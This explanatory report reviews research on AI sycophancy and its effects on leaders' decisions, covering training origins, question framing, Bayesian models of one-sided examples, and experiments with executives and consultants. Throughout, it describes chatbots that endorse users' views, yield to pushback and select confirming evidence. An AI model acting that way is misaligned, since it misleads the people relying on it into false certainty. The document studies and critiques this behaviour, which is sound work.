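Different kinds of sycophancy may also start at different stages of training. Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models and found that every base model already leaned towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and leaned more if that person was a professor rather than an unreliable stranger. Base models mostly kept their answers when a user only objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every version with later training gave up its answers more often than its base model did. If the user also named an alternative, several models abandoned the answers they had been most confident in almost as readily as their other answers.

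Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 series of models through 741 versions and found that most already gave way to the user before fine-tuning. In OLMo 3, the tendency jumped when developers added instruction-style text late in pre-training. That may partly explain why their results differ from those of Yao and colleagues, who tested older base models, but the methods also differed. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves and asked about moral dilemmas rather than facts.

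They also included a control that most studies lack, a neutral reply that applied no pressure. Partway through pre-training, OLMo 3 reversed its verdict 46% of the time after this reply. Some of what looks like deference in an early model is therefore instability, so Yang and colleagues' high rebuttal scores for base models are weak evidence of deference.

The new evidence shows that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, and in small open models it is often not the main one. Researchers can't tell from this evidence how much human ratings contribute to sycophancy in the commercial models most executives use, because the developers don't publish intermediate versions of those models.

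An organisation that adapts an open model for its own staff should also test the adapted version. Huang and Cai found that models built from the same base but trained differently afterwards yielded to the user on different questions, even when their average scores were similar.

### How the wording of a question steers the answer

If a chief executive asks, "Why will this acquisition succeed?", a model that answers the question as she put it will list reasons for success. Every reason may be true, but a capable model could probably list five good reasons for almost any acquisition, good or bad, so the list is hardly evidence that this one will succeed. In the terms introduced earlier, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The question "What is likely to happen if we buy this company?" allows the model to predict failure, so a favourable answer would be stronger evidence.

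Shapira and colleagues treat a belief implied by a question's wording as a stated opinion, so they count a model's endorsement of it as sycophancy when the belief is false. This kind of agreement seems to start early, since Yang and colleagues found that base models already tended to accept a user's framing and that later training changed this relatively little. One possible reason is that most writing builds on what came before it and rarely disputes it.

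In experiments with Google and ChatGPT, the marketing researchers Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky found that people tended to choose search terms that reflected what they already believed, and the narrow results gave them little reason to change their minds. As in the earlier example of a search for caffeine's health risks, a system can have this effect by returning what the user asked for, even if it has no tendency to flatter.

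In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested how the phrasing of an opinion affects a model's answer. They put about 42,600 factual questions to 14 open models, adding a correct or incorrect opinion in one of 21 phrasings. The most influential phrasing was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When the opinion was wrong, it lowered average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. The next most harmful phrasing, which attributed the answer to an expert in the field, lowered accuracy by 16 points.

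Part of this effect may not be sycophancy, because saying "we" may change the task, as Seo and colleagues point out. If a user has just said what "we" think, repeating it is a correct answer to the question of what "we" think. Another of their phrasings began the same way but ended by asking what "you" think, and it did less damage. Military staffs and company boards often write as "we", so a planner who asks "What do we expect the enemy to do?" may get back the staff's own estimate.

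Confident opinions influenced the models more than hesitant ones. But accuracy changed by at most two percentage points when users claimed to be experts or said they would evaluate the response. A senior officer who mentions his expertise may therefore get no more agreement than a junior one who doesn't, at least on factual questions, because stating an opinion already shifts the answer.

Models were also easier to sway on harder questions. In geography, a user's wrong opinion made them abandon 43% of their correct answers to the hardest questions but only 11% of those to the easiest. Larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions, but they were no better at finding the right answer when their first answer and the user's suggestion were both wrong. Leaders mostly need advice on hard questions, though few of these have a single correct answer, as the study's questions did.

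### Have the newest models improved?

Models released in the second half of 2026 still tend to agree with their users. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, in multi-turn conversations and found them often sycophantic by default. It didn't test their predecessors on the same conversations, so it can't show whether the tendency has weakened.

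*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026) compared models by release date and found no significant trend since 2024. Celebi and colleagues' test showed a drop from 80% for GPT-4 to 4% for GPT-5, but it used factual questions with one right answer. The July study measured whether models gave more reasons for a user's position than against it, agreed with the user and flattered them. A newer model may reject a false claim about international law because it has more accurate information about the law, but that information helps less when an executive asks whether her plan is a good one.

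How sycophantic a model is can also depend on how people access it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared models in their public chat windows with the same models accessed through the programming interface (API). A headquarters that builds its own planning tool on the API can't assume the tool will behave like the chat window, even if both use the same model.

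## Does an agreeable AI make people more certain of wrong beliefs?

It can. In experiments with number puzzles, political opinions and personal quarrels, people who dealt with an agreeable chatbot were more confident afterwards than people who received contrary examples or criticism. But when 1,510 people made a series of choices, an ordinary chatbot that leaned towards their views still moved them away from their first inclinations. The results differ partly because researchers compared agreeable chatbots with different alternatives, and because some measured confidence while others measured what people did.

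### How true examples can mislead a careful reasoner

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without stating anything false. Suppose a commander thinks the enemy raids only fuel depots, when it actually raids any supply site. He mentions his theory and asks for examples of recent raids, and the chatbot lists only raids on fuel depots. Every example is genuine, but the commander mistakes the list for a fair sample of all raids. Batista and Griffiths contrast this with hallucination, in which a model makes things up.

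They worked out what would happen to a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how the chatbot picks its examples. The user starts with some data, $d_0$, and gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability, $p(h \mid d_0)$. When a new example $d_1$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0).$$

The new belief in a hypothesis is proportional to the old belief multiplied by how likely the example would be if the hypothesis were true.

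An unbiased source draws its examples from the world:

$$d_1 \sim p(d \mid \text{true process}).$$

A sycophantic source draws them from whatever the user's stated hypothesis, $h^*$, would produce:

$$d_1 \sim p(d \mid h^*).$$

The user applies Bayes' rule in the same way whether the examples come from the world or from $h^*$. With examples from the world, the user gradually comes to favor the hypothesis that best predicts the world, and so reaches the truth if it is among the hypotheses under consideration. But $h^*$ is the best predictor of examples drawn from it, so those examples make the user surer of $h^*$ whether or not it is true.

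To see how fast this can happen, suppose the commander gives 60% to the narrow rule (only fuel depots) and 40% to the broad one (any supply site). The broad rule allows ten times as many examples, including all those that fit the narrow one, and each rule makes all its own examples equally likely. A raid on a particular fuel depot is then ten times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad rule. If the chatbot supplies one such raid, the odds on the narrow rule become

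$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times 10 = 15,$$

or about 94%. A second raid chosen the same way takes him above 99%.

If the broad rule is true, a randomly chosen raid has a nine in ten chance of falling outside the narrow rule and refuting it. If the commander knew that the chatbot had looked for an example that fit his belief, he should stay 60% confident, because the chatbot could have found a raid on a fuel depot under either rule.

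Batista and Griffiths also proved that the beliefs of a whole population of such users do not move on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

The proof assumes that users state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it, so 60% of users in the example state the narrow rule. The chance that the chatbot produces a given example is then $\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\, p(h^* \mid d_0)$. Bayes' rule divides by this same quantity to make the probabilities add up to 1, so the two cancel and the average belief does not change.

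With 100 users, 60 state the narrow rule and see an example that fits it. The other 40 state the broad rule and see an example drawn from the broad rule. For 4 of those 40, the example also fits the narrow rule, and for the other 36 it refutes the narrow rule.

| Source of the example | Users now 94% sure of the narrow rule | Users who have ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that suits each user's stated rule | 64 | 36 |
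| Random draw, if the broad rule is true | 10 | 90 |

The average belief in the first row is still 60%, but 64 users are now at about 94% and 36 are at zero. If the broad rule is true, those 64 are nearly sure of something false. After many more rounds, about 60 users would be certain of the narrow rule and about 40 of the broad one, whichever rule was true.

The result about averages depends on what users choose to say. If all 100 named the rule they thought more likely, all 100 would see an example that fitted the narrow rule, and the average belief would rise from 60% to 94%. A leader who asks for comments on a preferred plan probably behaves more like these users.

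United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model, in which the user responds to each round of agreement with a bolder version of the idea. Even an ideal reasoner can spiral into false certainty this way.

However, Batista and Griffiths assume that users believe the examples are unbiased. People who suspect a chatbot of choosing examples to please them can discount what it tells them, so the mathematics alone can't show how much real people are misled.

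### Guessing a number rule with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants first saw 2, 4, 6, and then a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them two more sequences. After each sequence, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess.

The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", the confirming version might offer 8, 10, 12, and the disconfirming version 2, 8, 14. Another version used a prepared list of random even numbers. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

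| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

About 94% of the people who used the default chatbot gave a wrong final answer, yet the group's average confidence rose. Batista and Griffiths found that confidence also rose, by 10.5 points, among people in the confirming group who failed to find the rule. So these participants became more certain of wrong beliefs after only two new examples.

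The gap in discovery rates between the default and random groups is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the confirming and disconfirming groups could be. The researchers also concluded that the default chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one, but their test for discovery allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either group's discovery rate.

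Random sequences helped more than sequences chosen to contradict the participant, possibly because a random sequence can rule out several similar guesses at once. The sequence 2, 8, 14, chosen to contradict "increases by 2", still fits "increasing even numbers" and "goes up in equal steps". A random sequence such as 40, 6, 18 rules out all three. Similarly, an adviser who disputes only a leader's exact claim may not rule out the nearly identical idea the leader turns to next.

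A fifth group used a chatbot with instructions to praise participants' thinking but no instructions about sequences. This group found the rule 11.8% of the time, so there is no sign that praise worsened the default chatbot's effect on discovery.

In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People may have given up when the sequences kept proving them wrong, leaving a more persistent or more able group behind. But dropout can't explain the main result. If 16% of the random group had left without giving a rule, and all of them would have failed to find the right one, the discovery rate would still be about 25%. If the missing participants' confidence had not changed at all, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

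A more important limitation is that nobody did the task without a chatbot. Wason's students had no computer and still mostly proposed sequences that fitted their own rule, so the default chatbot may have left people no worse off than they would have been alone. The random group also had help that no real adviser can give, because drawing fair examples of the rule requires already knowing it. The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had no attachment to their guesses.

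### More certain about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, most of them about a divisive political issue. The first experiment divided 1,083 Americans into four groups, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Three groups talked about gun control: one with ordinary GPT-4o, one with a version that validated their views, and one with a version that questioned them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. Participants rated their opinion and their certainty before and after the conversation.

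Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and made opinions 2.68 points more extreme. The questioning chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, but they came from a single short conversation. Ordinary GPT-4o did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would.

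That differs from the number task, where the default chatbot raised confidence almost as much as the confirming one. The arguments on both sides of gun control are well known, so an ordinary model may mention some from each. In the number task, the chatbot could offer only examples, and if those fitted the participant's rule, nothing else in the conversation could show that the rule was wrong.

The third experiment separated facts from validation. Rathje and colleagues instructed some chatbots to agree or disagree using facts, and others to do so without facts. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts drove the change in opinion, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the example of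 the commander who receives a list of genuine but selected raids. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from supportive facts hardening opinions and how much came from opposing facts softening them.

Participants also tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This resembles the mistake in Batista and Griffiths's model, where the user treats selected examples as a fair sample. It also suggests that people will discount evidence from a chatbot mainly when it contradicts them.

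The experiments don't show that anyone became more certain of a *wrong* belief, since people can reasonably disagree about gun control. The researchers measured opinions right after the conversation, so the effect may have faded by the next day. As of January 2026, the work was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

### Who was in the right?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026) compared language models' judgments of personal conflicts with other people's. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In every post, the forum's users had decided against the person asking. Eleven language models endorsed that person's behaviour in 51% of the cases on average.

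The researchers then ran three experiments. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves on the wrong side of one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

| | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
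| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

The figures compare people whose AI endorsed them with people whose AI criticised them. For the real conflicts, the 25% is about one point on a seven-point scale, from roughly 4.2 to 5.2. People also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Among those whose AI had criticised them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had endorsed them. Writing such a letter for an experiment is closer to behaviour than ticking a box, but it is much easier than making a real apology.

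Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling participants that a person had written the reply changed these effects, although participants trusted the reply more when they believed a person had written it. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A chief executive who describes a row with her finance director to a chatbot gives it only her side. If the reply also leaves out his side, she may wrongly feel that someone impartial has reviewed the dispute.

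The main weakness is that no group received a neutral reply. A one-point gap could mean that endorsement raised people's ratings, that criticism lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral group is hard to create because people often read "neutral" replies as approval. They could have learned more from a group that received no reply. In the study of real conflicts, nobody outside the conversation judged who had been at fault, so some people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

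### Choices with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann included a group that made the same decisions without any AI, which the number-rule and conflict studies lacked. Their 1,510 American participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, forecasting a company's earnings, or deciding how much to give a stranger. Many of the tasks involved real payments.

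For each task, participants read a description and said which way they were leaning. They then either made their decision right away or first spent about three minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann wanted to know whether the chatbot pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. They defined polarisation as the gap between the average choice of people who had leaned up (towards giving more, for instance) and the average choice of people who had leaned down. The chatbot's effect on this gap is

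$$\Delta\text{Polarisation} = \beta_{\text{up}} - \beta_{\text{down}},$$

where $\beta_{\text{up}}$ is how much talking to the chatbot changed the choices of people who had leaned up, and $\beta_{\text{down}}$ is the same for people who had leaned down. To compare different tasks, they measured everything in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely choices varied without a chatbot.

Without a chatbot, the choices of people leaning up and people leaning down were 1.03 SD apart. The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 SD and raised the second group's by 0.103 SD, which narrowed the gap by 0.216 SD, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would push the groups further apart.

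| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between the two groups' choices | −0.216 SD | −0.033 SD (not significant) |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, but 38% of its arguments supported the other side. Those arguments were more likely to be new to users, who had probably already thought of the reasons for their own view. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 SD smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot, so at least some of what they learned was useful.

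The more sycophantic chatbot did not polarise choices compared with no chatbot, though the margin of error allows for a polarising effect of up to about 0.04 SD. But it left people about 0.18 SD further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, a statistically clear difference. The extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the ordinary chatbot's moderating effect. The comparison with no chatbot is more relevant to an organisation deciding whether to let its managers use chatbots at all, while the comparison between chatbots is more relevant to one choosing which to use.

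Conlon and Schwardmann also checked which parts of sycophancy best predicted its effect on choices. The share of supporting arguments was the strongest predictor, and flattery was the weakest. This agrees with the results on political opinions, where facts affected people's views but validation didn't. A chatbot with a cool, professional tone may do as much harm as a gushing one if it selects the same arguments.

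Part of the moderating effect may come from the design of the tasks, three of which offered only two options. Someone who leans towards "yes" can't choose anything beyond "yes", so the gap would narrow even if the chatbot only made people waver at random. When the researchers replaced these choices with ratings of how certain people were, the effect shrank to −0.134 SD but did not disappear.

It is unclear whether the result would hold for opinions that matter to leaders. Participants formed their leanings after reading briefly about an unfamiliar task, and some of the benefit may have come from understanding the task better. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.36 SD among people who had initially misread the instructions and by 0.19 SD among the rest, although this difference could be due to chance. An executive who knows her industry better than the chatbot has less to learn from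 it, but the arguments it selects may still favour her first idea. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

Their participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the endorsing chatbot to the critical one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People may like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already provide and find more of it tiresome.

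### Why confidence, belief and choice can diverge

The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved people away from their first leaning but made them more certain of their final choice. Their certainty rose by 0.14 SD in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 SD in tasks without one. Participants in the symptom-checker experiment who switched to the AI's diagnosis also felt slightly more certain of their new answer.

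Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's certainty about their final choice and also their certainty about the direction they first favoured. Certainty about the final choice rose with the ordinary chatbot, but they found no significant sign that it had entrenched people in their original direction. Researchers might have concluded that the chatbot was hardening opinions if they had asked only how sure people were of their answers, and would have missed the rise in certainty if they had recorded only choices.

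Confidence can also rise after any conversation, agreeable or not. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed questions with one of four versions of a chatbot, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The average rise did not differ significantly between the versions. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a version designed to be objective, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary version. The evidence for differences of this kind was borderline once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. If the difference is real, an agreeable chatbot may do harm mainly by rarely giving people a reason to doubt themselves.

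More confidence is harmless if accuracy rises with it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did but reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. That combination tends to worsen the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, and a study that measured only whether choices polarised would have missed this.

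Belief and choice can come apart too, because a decision often depends only on whether a belief passes some threshold. Suppose a takeover would earn an executive's company £30 million if it succeeded and lose £20 million if it failed. Buying is worthwhile on average if the probability of success, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{gain} + \text{loss}} = \frac{20}{30 + 20} = 0.4.$$

Suppose a leader is 60% sure that a takeover will succeed, so she intends to buy the company. A chatbot then gives her examples of similar takeovers that worked, and she becomes 94% sure. She still intends to buy, so an experiment that recorded only her decision would show no effect from the chatbot.

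But suppose she could first pay £3 million for an investigation that would reveal whether the takeover would fail. When she is 60% sure the takeover will succeed, the investigation is well worth the price, because she expects it to save £8 million on average (a 40% chance of avoiding a £20 million loss). At 94%, she expects it to save only about £1.2 million, so she cancels it. If the chatbot chose its examples to suit her, the true chance of failure is still 40%, and she has cancelled the only step that could have revealed her mistake.

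Near the threshold, by contrast, a small change in belief can change her decision. If a chatbot's comments lowered her belief from 42% to 38%, she would abandon the takeover, and an experiment would record a complete reversal.

Few of the 30 tasks in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment involved choosing whether to look for more evidence before deciding. An agreeable chatbot could therefore have made participants less willing to check their decisions without much affecting the choices the researchers measured.

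## How do executives respond to AI advice, and does seniority matter?

The few experiments with executives suggest that they take AI advice seriously, sometimes more seriously than advice from a person. Other research has found that people who feel powerful are more confident in their own judgment and less willing to take advice. Both findings could be true, because the studies of power used human advisers.

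### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes the procedure. Participants saw a chart of the stock's recent price, which had risen sharply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and the rest to discuss the stock in small groups without AI. Everyone then made a second forecast.

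| | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | +$5.11 | −$2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Use of forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |

Çelebi gives the direction of the changes in accuracy but not their size.

The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, since someone who forecasts $142.37 seems to claim more precision than someone who forecasts $140. This measure is weak because an executive who copied $142.37 from ChatGPT's answer would count as more overconfident without feeling any surer. Asking each participant for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the price would have been better, although it would still take many forecasts to show whether people's ranges are too narrow.

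A bigger problem with the accuracy result is that the researchers judged every forecast against the same price on the same day. Suppose both groups first forecast $140 on average, then the ChatGPT group raised its average to about $145 and the peer group lowered its average to about $138. If the price ended at $130, the ChatGPT group would have become less accurate and the peer group more accurate. If it ended at $150, the reverse would be true. The published result therefore probably means that the price ended below most people's first forecasts.

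With 300 participants, the experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT and peers moved forecasts in different directions. But it has only one outcome for judging which direction was right, and more participants would not have changed that. To compare accuracy in general, researchers would need many stocks over many months. The number of months matters most, because shares in different companies often rise and fall together.

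### Did ChatGPT reinforce optimism or supply it?

Parra-Moyano and colleagues recorded what each executive thought before the advice arrived, which many studies of AI advice don't do. But the average change combines executives who expected the price to rise with those who expected it to fall. Suppose 75 of 100 executives first expected a rise and 25 expected a fall. The invented figures below show three ways ChatGPT could have raised the average forecast by $5.

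| What ChatGPT did | Change among those who expected a rise | Change among those who expected a fall | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced each person's expectation | +$10 | −$10 | +$5 |
| Made everyone more optimistic | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Pulled everyone towards its own high forecast | $0 | +$20 | +$5 |

Reinforcement would widen the gap between optimists and pessimists, general optimism would leave it unchanged, and a pull towards ChatGPT's own forecast would narrow it. The published averages can't distinguish between these effects, but separate results for optimists and pessimists could. Conlon and Schwardmann made a similar comparison between people who had leaned up and people who had leaned down. It would also help to know what the executives typed, because ChatGPT could adjust its answer to match someone's forecast only if the conversation revealed that forecast.

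Research on language models' stock forecasts suggests that some of the optimism could have come from ChatGPT itself. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that models put too much weight on a stock's recent performance, even though returns tend to reverse over short periods. The models' forecasts were also optimistic compared with both earlier and later returns. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, adds that models make these errors despite their knowledge of the biases, and that changing the prompt helps only modestly. A model's forecast for Nvidia could therefore be too optimistic even if the executive gave no hint of their own view.

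AI advice can also supply optimism and reinforce it at the same time. An executive who has just seen a steeply rising chart may expect the rise to continue, and a model that relies on past prices will tend to predict the same thing for the same reason. The matching forecast is therefore poor evidence that she is right, as in the case of the AI that had read the same X-ray as the radiologist.

The executives who talked with peers had also seen the chart, but they lowered their forecasts. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that people become wary of a price that has climbed so far, and that nobody in a group wants to look naive. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. One group consulted ChatGPT and the other talked with colleagues, but no group made a second forecast after thinking alone, so it is unclear how much of the $7.31 difference between the groups came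 from ChatGPT and how much from the conversations.

### Senior executives and research investments

In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. The executives found advice from an AI more trustworthy than advice from a person. AI advice also influenced their choices and led them to rate the decision more highly, partly because they thought using an AI made the process more structured.

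Keding and Meissner call this overreliance, but they do not mention in their abstract testing whether the advice was right or recording what the executives favoured beforehand. The finding about perceived quality is more worrying. A board that thinks an investment was well judged because software recommended it has less reason to review the decision, whether or not the software was good.

The Israeli military personnel described earlier had the opposite preference, approving strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people. The stakes may partly explain the difference. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know*, a review of many studies found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but rate AI advice just as highly when they are only evaluating it. They are also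 more open to AI when little is at stake. Although the review covered consumers rather than executives, it gives reason to doubt that executives would trust AI as much with their own company's money as they did in a written scenario.

### Consultants who were right more often without AI

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with the Boston Consulting Group, a large management consultancy, to build a problem with a right answer, and tested consultants on it. The consultants had to tell a company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but interview notes held details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4, given the same material, would reach the wrong conclusion.

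Researchers randomly assigned 373 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some instruction in how to write prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not ask the consultants which brand they favoured before they used GPT-4. Everyone first did an exercise without AI, but it was about sales channels and measured skill. Since about 85% of consultants working without AI found the right brand, GPT-4 must have led many consultants to a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided. This looks more like automation bias than confirmation bias. GPT-4 may also have confirmed a wrong hunch for some others, but there is no way to identify them from the experiment.

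Training consultants to write prompts may have made things worse, perhaps by making them trust the tool more. However, the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

The people who graded the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness did not know which brand was correct. They gave higher coherence scores to consultants who had used GPT-4, even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. A chief executive may therefore find a mistaken report more convincing because her staff used AI, even if she did not use it herself.

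The experiment doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers deliberately chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. In another part of the study, 385 consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing a new shoe and planning its launch. Those who had the AI worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. The model dates from spring 2023, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may be able to do a task that an older one couldn't. A newer model might well solve the brand case, but staff would still have to notice the cases it can't solve.

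An explanation can make people more likely to follow a bad AI recommendation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries in an innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's verdict of pass or reject, and some saw the verdict with an explanation. Four human experts provided the benchmark. According to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, evaluators were more inclined to follow an incorrect verdict when it came with an explanation. They turned down promising ideas and approved poor ones on the AI's recommendation.

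This is a particular risk when a leader knows something the system doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that people trusted an AI more when they could see its reasoning, but made less use of their private knowledge. For example, a sales director may know from a dinner conversation that a major customer is about to leave. If the AI gives five sound reasons to expect growth without accounting for that loss, she may forget to ask whether the forecast still holds.

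### Power, confidence and other people's advice

These studies examine how people respond to AI, but not whether their rank matters. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) proposes that power makes people more confident in their own judgment and therefore less willing to take advice. The paper reports four studies testing this idea, two of which randomly assigned people to feel more or less powerful.

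In one experiment, 254 adults estimated how much money was in each of three jars of coins shown in photographs. They then wrote about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or what they had eaten recently. After rating their confidence in their estimates, they saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. In a second experiment, 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven universities and wrote about having or lacking power. The table shows the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their own estimates towards the advice (0.5 means halfway).

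| | Lacked power | Wrote about meals | Had power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: weight of advice | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Coins: confidence in first estimates | 3.90 | 3.96 | 4.32 |
| Tuition: weight of advice | 0.25 | – | 0.19 |
| Tuition: confidence in first estimates | 3.18 | – | 3.78 |

In both experiments, the people who wrote about having power made first estimates that were no more accurate than anyone else's. The writing exercise raised their confidence without giving them any information about coins or tuition fees, so that confidence was not a good reason to ignore advice.

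Giving advice too little weight can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose a manager forecasts sales of 120 units, an adviser forecasts 90, and actual sales are 100. If the manager gives the advice a weight of 0.28, the final forecast is about 112. With a weight of 0.19, it is about 114, and with a weight of 0.5, it is 105. Equal weighting works so well here because one forecast is too high and the other is too low. It would help less if both were too high, which could easily happen if the manager and an AI had extrapolated from the same chart.

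The evidence that power makes final judgments worse is weaker than the study's title suggests. In the tuition experiment, people who had written about having power were off by an average of $10,015 in their final estimates, compared with $8,748 for the others. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. In the coin experiment, the advice was always correct to the nearest dollar, so anyone who resisted it was bound to do worse.

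See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still working full-time, and asked their co-workers how open each person was to advice. The simple correlation between power at work and taking advice was −0.09, which was not statistically significant. It became significant, at −0.12, after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how good a leader the person seemed. The link may therefore be slight in real workplaces. Co-workers also tended to say that good leaders took more advice, although people who like a colleague may rate them highly on everything.

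Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, tested whether powerful people listen to experts. Most participants gave experts' advice more weight than novices' advice, but those who felt powerful discounted both equally. Tost and colleagues attribute this partly to rivalry, since an expert threatens a powerful person's standing. When they encouraged powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, those participants gave experts' advice more weight than novices'.

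### Would a leader accept correction from a machine?

Powerful people may ignore advice because they are overconfident or because they see the adviser as a rival, and these explanations lead to different predictions about AI. Overconfident leaders should discount an AI that disagrees with them just as they discount a person. Leaders concerned about rivals should accept advice more readily from an AI, because it doesn't compete with them for promotion. For example, a general might accept a correction from a computer in private that he would resist from a colonel in front of his staff.

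Still, See and colleagues cite evidence that managers may resist decision aids when they worry about losing power. For example, a regional director whose authority rests on knowing her market may not welcome software that makes her knowledge available to head office.

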